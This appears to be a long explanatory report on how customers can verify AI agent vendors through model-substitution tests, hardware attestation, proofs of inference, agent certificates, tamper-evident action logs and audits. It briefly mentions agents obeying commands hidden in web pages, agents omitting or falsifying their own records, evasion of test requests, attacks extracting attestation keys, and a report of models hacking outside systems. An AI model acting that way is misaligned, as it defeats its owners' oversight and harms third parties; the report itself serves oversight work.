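The damage could be severe. Helme cites tools that install themselves by downloading a script and running it without checking its signature. Someone who impersonated the download site could run their own code on the machine, often with full control. Automated build systems are another attractive target, since they download outside software while holding the passwords and keys a company uses to publish its own.

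Repairing this software took more work than blocking a key in Chrome. Mozilla advised anyone who maintained a list of authorities to block the weak intermediates or, if they could not, to consider removing the roots above them. Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from the list it shares with other software, although Jackson warned that some servers would stop working for those users until the servers got new certificates. Even with eMudhra's root removed, a program that accepted the Sectigo root could still accept a forgery.

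The main suppliers moved quickly. The people who handled the disclosure warned the maintainers of these lists on 19 October, a day before the public announcement. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists patched versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Go, Node.js, Python's package installer and more than a dozen others, with a few still pending.

Installing the patches is slower. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products contain their own lists of authorities, that each list may need a separate update, and that most organisations have no inventory of them. Fox expects old releases, forgotten software packages and embedded devices to remain exposed longest.

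Shorter certificate lifetimes won't solve this problem, because the attacker holds the signing key and can forge a new certificate whenever one expires. The original eMudhra intermediates are valid until April 2040. Until then, a device that still trusts them, checks neither revocation nor logs, and never gets an update could accept a forged certificate for any website.

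## Can a customer check which model and software handled a request?

An agent vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Large models are expensive to run, so a vendor could save money by sending some requests to a smaller one. It could also use a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers set by training) less precisely and so needs less memory. The reason may be innocent, such as a shortage of servers at a busy hour, but the customer still doesn't get the advertised model and usually can't tell.

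There is good evidence that some resellers do this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models in violation of the original companies' terms. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 failed an identity test based on answers to prepared questions. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

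The identity test isn't conclusive. When the researchers tested it on services they had set up, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. They also used the original companies' services as the baseline, so the audit can't show whether those companies ever substitute models themselves.

### Testing a model by its answers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the methods available to a customer who can send requests and read the replies but can't look inside the vendor's servers.

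| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Models gave their family name at most, and a hidden instruction to claim another name often worked |
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, the same as guessing |
| Compare many replies statistically with genuine ones | When a quantised copy answered 20% of requests, the test caught it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest vendor |
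| Run standard benchmarks | Quantised copies mostly scored close to the originals |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave to each word | The strongest signal, but the customer needs the model's weights, and few vendors reveal these probabilities in full |

Quantised (compressed) copies were especially hard to detect. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but it could not tell a model from its own quantised copy.

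Looking for an exact match doesn't work either, because even an honest vendor would have failed the test. Over 100 questions, the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those the researchers generated on their own machines, even with randomness turned off, which in theory should make a model give the same answer every time. Differences in chips and software probably caused the mismatches.

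Newer tests are much better at detecting a vendor that replaces the model for every request. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service to pick a number or a colour at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and these differ from model to model. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from the original company's service. It was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models examined closely, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions that made economic sense for the seller and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases.

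Both tests need a trusted source of the genuine model. A reseller's customer can use the original company as that source, but a customer who doubts that company has nothing to compare its answers with.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run the advertised model themselves and calculate how improbable each of the service's replies would be if that model had written it. An honest vendor may use settings that make all its replies a little more or less predictable, so the test first corrects for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look very improbable and compares that number with the number for honest services.

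This test can catch a vendor that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. When the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the substitute answered 5%, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending mostly on the substitute model. The previous release of the same model was the hardest to catch, and in one setting the test almost never caught it even when it answered a quarter of the requests. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest services.

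All these tests work better for companies that sell direct access to a model than for agent vendors. An agent vendor adds its own instructions, tools and search results, and Miao and colleagues warn that their test can't distinguish such additions from a different model. Mei and colleagues had this problem with a service that openly adds its own instructions. Their test flagged the service in 79% of audits under one set of conditions and 99% under another.

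### What 60 spot checks can miss

Suppose a vendor sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. A customer checks 60 requests with a perfect test, which always recognises the cheaper model and never raises a false alarm. Each request has a 95% chance of going to the right model, so the chance that all 60 do, and that the customer notices nothing, is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. Sixty perfect checks would therefore catch this vendor about 95 times in 100.

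Real tests recognise only some of the cheaper model's answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for this case. If a share ε of requests goes to the cheaper model, and the test recognises a share q of its answers, the chance that m checks all miss it is

(1 − εq)ᵐ

If the test recognises half of the cheaper model's answers, 60 checks have a 22% chance of missing the substitution, and the customer needs about 120 checks to bring that chance back down to 4.6%. If it recognises only a tenth, the chance of missing the substitution with 60 checks is 74%.

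False alarms make detection harder. Suppose the test flags every answer from the cheaper model but also 1% of genuine answers. Sixty checks of an honest vendor would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. Waiting for three alarms before accusing a vendor reduces the risk of a false accusation to about 2%, but the customer would then miss the dishonest vendor about 30% of the time.

The number of checks also depends on how different the two models are. In trials with commercial models that were easy enough to tell apart, Zhang, Zhang and Qin typically needed about 64 requests to detect a service that substituted another model 5% of the time, and about 8 when it did so 40% of the time. Halving the share of substituted requests roughly doubles the number of checks for such pairs, and quadruples it for models that answer very similarly. In a larger trial, the method didn't work reliably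 for 54 of 272 pairs, because the models were too similar or the advertised model's answers were too ordinary.

These figures assume that the vendor treats test requests like any others. Benchmark problems and repeated questions about random numbers are easy to recognise, and Cai and colleagues describe how a vendor could send them to the genuine model while sending other requests to the cheaper one. If the vendor recognises nine tests in ten, the chance that 60 otherwise perfect checks miss the substitution rises from 4.6% to 74%. If it recognises every test, no number of checks will reveal the substitution. Customers can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary work as test material, as Mei and colleagues' method allows.

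### Checking the server before sending the request

A customer's device can instead check the server that will handle the request. It does this through attestation, a statement signed by hardware saying what software is running on a machine. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design, which works roughly as follows:

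1. The server's security hardware measures the software, which means that it computes a hash of it. The server can run only code that Apple has signed.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key tied to that particular server.
3. The user's device verifies the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of Apple's software releases.
4. If it finds a match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends them nothing.

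Apple can't quietly remove a release from its log, just as a certificate log's operator can't quietly remove a certificate. Researchers can download the released software, confirm that its hash is in the log, and examine it for problems such as code that stores users' requests. Apple also provides tools to run a version of the software on a Mac, and pays for reports of important flaws.

The device checks the server before every request, so unlike with spot checks, a vendor gains nothing by recognising tests. The user doesn't have to do anything, much as Chrome users don't when the browser rejects a certificate that lacks proof of logging.

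Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so for weeks a phone may accept software that no outsider has examined. The hash in the log prevents Apple from later publishing a different version and passing it off as the one it used.

Apple also controls more of its system than any one company controls of the certificate system. It designs the servers' chips, writes their software, approves each release and makes the phones that do the checking. A customer has to trust that the chips report accurately and that the phone performs the check. Outsiders can examine the phone's software too, so this arrangement is still much better than a privacy policy alone.

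### Which model is on the server?

Apple promises to log measurements of code. It protects model files against tampering the same way it protects code, but a customer who wants to know which model answered also needs a public record of the model's measurement.

Model signing could help customers check which model a server has loaded. The developer hashes the weights file and signs the hash, and the server's attestation includes the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the server has loaded exactly the model the developer released. Cai and colleagues point out that customers would need a reliable way to obtain and verify these hashes.

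Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its hash, but a closed model's hash is only a label because outsiders can't inspect the file behind it. Customers could still use a public log of these labels to see each time the vendor replaced or altered the model, which they often can't do today.

An agent vendor would also have to log its standing instructions and list of tools, since the model is only part of the agent. It could log only their hashes to keep the text secret.

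Attestation need not slow a model much. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on a single graphics chip, with and without the secure mode that attestation requires. With 64 requests at once, the secure mode reduced total output by less than 3%. The first word of each answer took 79 milliseconds to arrive in secure mode, up from 68.

### The same design on Google's servers

Apple had to adapt the design when it began using Google's data centres. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the move on 8 June, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains the changes.

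| | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple's own chips | NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip |
| Basis of the attestation | Apple's security hardware | For parts that could leak user data, security hardware from at least two independent makers |
| Protection against altered machines | Apple images the parts, seals each server and checks it again on arrival | Apple keeps an append-only record of every machine in the service |
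| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

The requirement for two chip makers resembles Chrome's rule about two log operators. A flaw in one company's chips would not be enough to fake the attestation for the most sensitive parts. Apple's own data centres have no second maker, so in this respect customers have to take less on trust with the Google version.

In June, however, Apple described the Google version as a summer preview that would gain the full set of protections gradually. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google executives, wrote that month that the platform met Apple's goals, but Google had helped build it. The expansion is good evidence that attestation can work across several makers' hardware, but weaker evidence that AI vendors in general will adopt it, because Apple controls the software in both places.

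### What someone with access to the server could do

Attestation depends on secret keys inside the hardware. Someone who extracted the right key could sign a false measurement, and customers' devices would accept it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the known weaknesses of secure hardware.

In October 2025, academic researchers published two practical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that require physical access to a server. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory chips, watches the encrypted data passing between them, and works out the keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

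That reply may satisfy a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts and worries mainly about hackers. It is less reassuring to an AI vendor's customer, who wants protection from the vendor or its cloud provider, whichever owns the building and can open the machines.

To guard against physical attackers, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine and switching on a tamper sensor. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an observer from outside Apple watches. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process.

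Apple also tries to limit the damage if someone compromises a server. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the request carries no information that identifies the user. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who controlled one server could read a small share of requests but couldn't choose which users' requests those were.

These measures protect well against thieves and rogue employees, but less well if Apple itself decided to cheat, since Apple runs most of the checks. A customer worried about that relies on the observer, the auditor and Apple's reputation.

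### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model to produce an answer) does not require trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the request produces that answer. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights, and a vendor that used a different model could not produce a valid proof.

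Such proofs exist, but they are far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 44 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take two months. Another system, on a model with 13 billion weights, would need roughly 23 days to prepare its commitments for an answer of that length and 18 more to prove it.

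Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that proofs require by proving less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes that the vendor commit to the intermediate results of the calculation, so that a customer can audit a run with a few short proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proofs to models with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of the model's layers, the successive stages of the calculation. As with other spot checks, sampling may miss a change confined to one layer if that layer isn't selected.

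The proof in *Seal, Then Sample* also covers a repeat of the calculation in a standard numerical form. It can show that the model produces the answer, but not that the vendor's server originally ran the model. This hardly matters to many customers, who get the answer they paid for either way, but it matters more to someone who wants to know where their data went.

Some methods need less computation but give up the cryptographic guarantee. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the vendor records a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. A checker with the same weights recomputes those results and compares them with the fingerprint, which takes much less time than generating the answer. *VeriLLM* (2025), designed for networks of independently owned servers, also makes checks indistinguishable from live requests. Each server commits to its intermediate results before it is told which ones to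 reveal.

These methods work well when outsiders have the weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to give them to a trusted checker.

### Following an agent's request to the model's supplier

When an agent vendor uses another company's model, as HubSpot does, no signature connects the agent's answer to that company. Grigor and colleagues propose Verifiable Execution Traces to supply that connection.

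The agent's operator publishes an identity document that names the agent's model and tools and specifies how to verify each. When the agent contacts the model company, it sets up the encrypted connection jointly with a notary, an outside party whose help it needs to complete the connection. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a cryptographic commitment to them. The operator can later reveal some or all of the exchange, and anyone can verify that it took place with the model company's server, without the company having to change anything.

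Grigor and colleagues measured how much this slows an agent down. A direct request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With the notary, the first message took about 2.5 seconds. The 32nd message of a conversation took 6.6 seconds, mainly because the agent sends the whole conversation again each time. A relay inside secure hardware took only about 2 seconds, but it handles the messages unencrypted, so the customer has to trust that hardware to keep them secret.

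The researchers also built a trading agent that supplies a proof with each decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary and 4.2 seconds with the relay, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

| Method | What the customer can check | Measured cost | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software the server is running | Less than 3% of total output on a busy server, for a model with 8 billion weights | The hardware and those with access to it |
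| Cryptographic proof | That the committed model leads to this answer | About 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Notarised connection | That the answer came from the named company's server | 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal time for a first message, and 2 to 8 times for the 32nd | The notary and the model company |

The notary's signature would stop an agent vendor from inventing an answer and attributing it to Anthropic or OpenAI. It would not show which model those companies ran, because the method assumes they behave as advertised. A customer who doubts them would need attestation from their servers as well.

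The operator can also withhold answers it doesn't like or present an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest using trusted timestamps to detect old proofs, but detecting withheld answers requires a complete record of what the agent did.

### The right software can still behave badly

A vendor could pass all these checks with an agent that obeys commands hidden in a web page, as Perplexity's Comet did. The hardware would correctly measure the flawed software and sign the measurement, which would match an entry in the log. The customer would know which software had handled the request, but the checks would not reveal the flaw.

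A researcher who reads Apple's released server code may be able to tell whether it stores users' requests. But nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so outsiders have to test its behaviour, and their tests may miss the situation in which it fails.

Attestation would make those tests more useful. When an outside laboratory tests an agent today, customers can't tell whether the vendor has since changed it. If the laboratory published hashes of the model, software and instructions it tested, a customer's device could accept only that exact version. The test results would then apply to the agent the customer is using, though web pages, files and outside services could still cause it to behave in ways the laboratory didn't observe.

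## Can an agent's actions be recorded so that the vendor cannot rewrite them?

An agent can run exactly the software its vendor advertised and still buy the wrong thing, so a customer also needs a reliable record of what the agent did. Today the vendor's software usually writes that record, and the vendor can edit it before anyone else sees it.

After a disputed purchase, the customer would want to know whom the agent was acting for, what it was allowed to do, and what it did. Engineers have proposed certificates to show the first two and receipts to show the third. A receipt is a signed record that a particular action took place or that someone entered it in a log.

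### Whom the agent acts for

Companies often can't tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 22% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while about 46% let them share API keys, which are passwords for software. If two agents use the same key, a shop can't tell from its records which one placed an order.

An agent identity certificate gives each agent its own key and name. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the website certificate format for this purpose. The certificate would name the organisation, the type of agent, the individual copy and, optionally, the person who delegated the task. If the agent passed part of the task to a second agent, the second agent's certificate would contain a hash of the first one's, so a shop could trace the delegation back. Certificates would last an hour by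 default, and public logs would record them.

A shop could check such a certificate much as a browser checks a website's. A fraudster can get a valid website certificate for a domain they own, and an agent's certificate would likewise identify the agent without showing that it behaves well. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so knowing what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave.

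Sharif tries to go further by putting a trust score from 0 to 100 in each certificate. The score falls over time without fresh evidence of good behaviour. A shop could verify that the issuer gave an agent a score of 72, but not that the agent deserved it, so this is still reputational trust. Sharif also expects each organisation that operates agents to run the authority that signs their certificates, so the score might come from the agent's own operator.

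### What the agent was allowed to do

Sharif's certificates can also list the tools an agent may use and limit its spending. An agent that delegates work may pass on only some of its own permissions. But a list of tool names doesn't show whether someone has since changed the tools.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties the certificate to the tools themselves. The certificate contains a hash of the agent's complete tool list, which gives each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions:

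hash in certificate = SHA-256(name₁, version₁, code hash₁, permissions₁; name₂, …)

When the agent asks for access to a service, the service recomputes the hash from the agent's current list and refuses access if it has changed. Suppose a company has approved a purchasing agent with one tool for searching catalogues and another for placing orders. If the agent adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, the hash changes, and the certificate stops working until a person or organisation authorises the new list. Replacing a tool's code has the same effect, even if its name and version stay the same.

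The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. Zhou also tested the whole system on chains of 5 to 20 agents that made real calls to language models. The system added less than 0.02% overhead and detected all seven kinds of attack as they happened, without false alarms. Zhou chose the attacks, so the trial shows that the design works as intended but doesn't measure how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

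The protection is weaker for tools whose code is secret. For these, Zhou hashes only the public description, which includes the name, the version and the format of requests. The supplier could therefore rewrite the code while keeping the same description and hash. An ordering tool that runs on a shop's own servers would probably be treated this way.

The service also has to trust that the list it receives is the one the agent is using. Attestation could help confirm this, but a hash alone can't.

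An agent can misuse approved tools. Zhou leaves the conversation and the agent's memory out of the hash because they change with every task. A malicious web page could therefore trick the agent into ordering 200 chairs instead of 20 while its certificate remained valid.

### One purchase, from record to receipt

The most established design for logging such a purchase is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general system for putting signed statements in public or private logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes it as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency (CT). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. Its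 examples concern software components, not AI agents, but a SCITT log can accept any kind of statement.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes what a record of an agent's work should contain. It is an individual draft, meaning its authors submitted it on their own and the IETF has not endorsed it.

Suppose a company tells its agent to buy 20 chairs for no more than €2,500, and the agent pays €2,900. With the two designs combined, the purchase would go through five steps:

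1. **Record.** The vendor's software writes down the company's instruction, the model used, each tool call and its result, and the times. It can include the model's reasoning if the vendor makes that available.
2. **Signature.** The vendor signs the record when the task ends or at a set checkpoint.
3. **Log entry.** The vendor sends the signed record to a log. The log's operator verifies the signature, applies its published rules for admission, and adds the record to a Merkle tree. The rules are in the log too, so auditors can check whether the operator followed them.
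4. **Receipt.** The operator signs a proof that the entry is in the tree. The vendor attaches this receipt to the record and gives the company a copy.
5. **Later check.** When the company disputes the charge, it verifies the vendor's signature and the receipt using public keys. It doesn't need to contact the log.

The vendor might now wish the instruction had allowed €3,000, but if it changed the figure, the record would no longer match the signature or the receipt. It could sign and log a new version, but the new entry would have a later date and the old one would remain.

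A SCITT receipt is stronger evidence than a certificate's SCT, which is only a promise to log the certificate, because a SCITT operator must log an entry before releasing its receipt.

The log's operator could still try to show different trees to different people. RFC 9943 forbids this but lets each operator choose how to prevent it. A vendor can register the same record with several logs so a customer doesn't depend on one operator.

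Work on a standard for agents is at an early stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject, aiming to form a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined in July. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) continues the work as an individual draft, updated in September. The draft on conversation records also has a newer version, dated 31 August.

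### What the vendor can leave out

Suppose the agent also signed the company up for a delivery service at €40 a month, and the vendor's software left this out of the record. The signature, log entry and receipt would all be genuine, so every check would pass. The vendor could also log an instruction that the company never gave.

RFC 9943 (Birkholz et al.) states that registering a statement proves only who produced it, and that issuers can choose which statements to register. The draft on conversation records warns that an agent in control of its own recording "can omit or falsify entries".

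Chrome enforces Certificate Transparency by rejecting unlogged certificates, but these designs have no similar defence. A shop will take the money and send the chairs whether or not the purchase is logged.

Taking the recording away from the agent doesn't help much if the vendor still controls it. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, the platform that manages an agent signs the log entries so that the agent can't forge or omit them. But the same platform runs the log, and nobody else may submit entries, so a vendor that ran the platform could still leave something out. The log would also miss the chair purchase, because the events it must record are an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, retirement and revocation. Hood leaves the rules for outside witnesses to a later version.

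To detect omissions, customers need evidence from someone the vendor doesn't control.

### Refusing an action without a receipt

The shop could require a receipt from the log, as Chrome requires SCTs. RFC 9943 already advises relying parties not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a log they trust. For purchases, the agent would have to log its order first, then send the shop the order with its receipt. The shop would compare the two and refuse any order that wasn't logged or that differed from the logged version.

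This would protect strongly against omission, since an unlogged order would fail before any money moved. The vendor would have to log the order before the agent placed it, so a record signed at the end of the task would come too late, but a checkpoint just before the order would work.

The shop could confirm the goods and the price, but not the company's €2,500 limit, which it never saw. The company could sign its instruction so that the vendor couldn't invent a different one.

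The obstacle is commercial, because a shop that refuses an order loses a sale and the customer can buy the chairs elsewhere. A single shop lacks the power that Chrome has over websites, though a payment network might have it.

### Letting the shop sign

The shop could also write the record itself. It would sign each receipt with a key that the agent and its vendor never hold, so they couldn't forge one. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, builds a system called Sello on this idea and compares it to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of a lost object.

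When the agent orders the chairs, it shows the shop a token, a signed file that proves it has authority to act for the company. The token also contains the company's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers that key, so the agent can't substitute another. The shop handles the order and writes a short record containing the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts the record so that only the company can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.

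The company later searches the log for a hash of its token, then verifies and decrypts the records it finds. If the delivery service also used Sello, the log would contain the service's receipt even though the vendor had left the subscription out of its own account. The company would learn that the agent had successfully used the service, and when. It might not learn the price, because the receipt contains only hashes of the request and reply unless the service adds more detail.

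In Figuera's tests on an Apple laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. At the measured speed for batches, a company could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine and leave out the time to reach a real one. A shop could send the receipt after answering the agent, so this wait need not delay the purchase.

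Sello also uses the log's clock to limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Once a shop has revoked a key, customers reject any receipt that the log received after the revocation, even if the thief backdated it. Chrome relied on log timestamps for a similar reason when it distrusted Entrust.

Figuera compared Sello with seven related systems and concluded that none of them has the receiving service sign the receipts. That may understate what one of them, Signet, does. By Figuera's own description, Signet lets a server that receives an agent's request sign its response with its own key.

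The bigger problem is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May 2026. Services have little reason to do extra work for an agent's owner. If an agent used only services without Sello, it would leave no receipts, and the owner couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had done nothing. A dishonest service could also agree with the vendor to sign a false receipt. And if the agent acted under a token the owner didn't know about, the owner's search would miss those actions.

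The log's operator can hide receipts too. If it returned only 10 of the company's 20 receipts, all 10 would pass every check. The company could download the whole log and search it, as monitors do with certificates, or ask shops to send each receipt to several logs.

Receipts from shops would be most useful when compared with the vendor's record. A receipt with no matching entry suggests that the record omits an action. If an entry has no receipt, the vendor may have invented the action or the shop may have failed to report it. Figuera proposes such comparisons but has not built a tool for them. Companies can already roughly compare an agent's log with order confirmations and card statements, which the vendor doesn't write.

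### Recording actions on the customer's own computer

Some actions, such as deleting a folder, have no outside recipient who could sign a receipt. For *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built PunkGo to record such actions by agents on a person's own computer. The agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, which checks their permissions and usage budget, adds an entry to a local Merkle tree, and returns a receipt. The program can also hold a risky action for the user's approval and log the answer.

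On a desktop computer, PunkGo typically took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds to process an action. It handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long and took about 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries but found it impractical because the program reloads the whole tree for each new entry.

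Zhang also altered one of five entries directly in the database to test whether PunkGo would reveal the tampering. The altered entry no longer matched its proof.

Zhang's goal is a complete record of every agent action, but PunkGo can record only what agents submit. The agent runs each command itself, then submits hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo doesn't check that they are accurate. It also doesn't record the attempts it refuses. In one test it blocked five forbidden actions and logged none of them, though an owner would probably want to know that an agent had tried.

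Anyone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo and rebuild the log from scratch. On a home computer, the owner usually has that control, so PunkGo gives some protection against a vendor whose agent runs there, but on a vendor's server the vendor would have it. Zhang suggests running PunkGo inside secure hardware and publishing the root of its tree elsewhere, but has done neither.

| Design | Who writes the record | What can escape it | Status |
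|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation records in a SCITT log | The vendor's software, in the usual case | Anything the software omits or misstates | SCITT is a Proposed Standard; the record format is an individual draft |
| AGTP log | The platform that manages the agent | Purchases and other ordinary actions | Individual draft |
| Sello | The service that receives the action | Actions that involve no participating service | Research prototype |
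| PunkGo | A program on the user's computer | Actions the agent doesn't submit, and refused attempts | Research prototype |

### What privacy hides from monitors

A record of an agent's work can reveal far more than a website certificate. Birkholz and colleagues warn in their draft on conversation records that such a record may contain passwords, personal data that a tool retrieved, or a model's guesses about someone's health or politics. Few companies would publish this, so the designs allow vendors and shops to log hashes or encrypted text instead.

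SCITT lets the vendor sign and log a hash of the record instead of the record itself. The vendor or the customer keeps the record and can later show it to an auditor, who checks that it matches the hash. But a hash can reveal a short, predictable record. If a log contained hashes of orders from a furniture catalogue, a competitor could hash every likely order and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

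Encryption also leaves some information visible. Anyone reading a Sello log can see which service signed a receipt and the hash of the agent's token. If a clinic and a pharmacy both issued receipts for the same token, an outsider could link the receipts without knowing whose they were. Each service also receives the token itself, so a shop could look up the other participating services where the agent had used that token. Using a separate token for each service would reduce this risk, but the owner would have more tokens to track.

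Tool lists can be sensitive too, because they may reveal to competitors how a company's agents work. Zhou describes a form of signature that lets an agent prove it has the required permissions without showing the full list. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds in the version with this feature, about 140 times as long as in the basic version.

This secrecy makes outside monitoring much less useful. Outsiders noticed Fina's unauthorised certificates because they could read them. If a log of agent actions were encrypted, outsiders could count the entries and check that nobody had removed any, but they couldn't see that an agent had ordered 200 chairs by mistake. They also couldn't see that one vendor's agents kept exceeding their spending limits, unless enough customers compared their records. Each customer would have to watch its own entries, and Cloudflare's missed alerts suggest that many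 would not.

Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt so that both its owner and a regulator can read it. This would restore some outside scrutiny, but the regulator could then follow everything a company's agents did at participating services. Figuera has not built this feature.

Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data erased. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the data must be erased. The Merkle tree would still verify because it contains hashes of the encrypted text. PunkGo can't do this yet. The draft on conversation records recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, but suggests storing personal data separately so that a company can delete it sooner and keep only the hashes. After the deletion, the log would still prove that a record had existed, but nobody could use it to find out what the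 agent had done. A company that lost its private key for Sello would have the same problem with all its past receipts.

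## Can audits and incident reports show what a log cannot?

A vendor could log every action its agent took and still have skipped the safety tests it advertised. Those tests happen inside the company before release, and so do decisions about who may copy the model's weights or whether to delay a launch because an engineer is worried. A log helps a little, because a vendor that logs the hash of a test report on the day it's finished can't quietly rewrite the results later. But the hash doesn't show whether the tests were any good, or whether the vendor left out others with worse results.

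Someone has to inspect the company from the inside to check claims like these. For certificate authorities, logs already expose the certificates, while auditors inspect procedures and how the authorities handle their keys. But audits can miss serious problems. According to eMudhra, two audits failed to notice private keys as small as 4. Incident reports are the other source of inside information, and they depend even more on the company's honesty.

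### Four claims that need an inspector

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for companies that develop the most capable models. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Much of what the auditors would examine is relevant to claims that agent vendors already make.

| The vendor's claim | What an inspector could examine | Why outsiders can't check it |
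|---|---|---|
| We tested the agent thoroughly | Test logs, and a sample of the tests run again | The vendor chooses which results to publish |
| Our model and your data are secure | Storage of the weights, access to the hardware, staff practice | Publishing the details would help thieves |
| Our safeguards prevent misuse | The model with its safeguards switched off, then on | Customers see only the protected version |
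| We follow our own safety policy | Release checklists, records of decisions, interviews with staff | The decisions happen in private |

The claim about safety policy may be the hardest to check from outside. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's published policies, but an auditor with access to internal messages and staff might have.

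The proposal covers only companies that train frontier models (those no more than a year behind the best) or significantly extend them, for instance by adding tools. It excludes companies that merely build another firm's system into their products, as many sellers of business agents probably do. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. HubSpot's customers would therefore need good audits of both HubSpot and OpenAI.

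### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs criteria to test a company against. WebTrust supplies these for certificate authorities, but AI auditors have far fewer. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one released in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST.

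A company that promised little would easily pass an audit that checked only whether it kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of leading developers with four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The policies fully covered only information security. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends that auditors test a company's claims and also apply criteria that are set through broad consultation and do not depend on those claims.

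Writing those criteria will be hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Criteria for conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, should be easier to agree on than criteria for an agent's safety.

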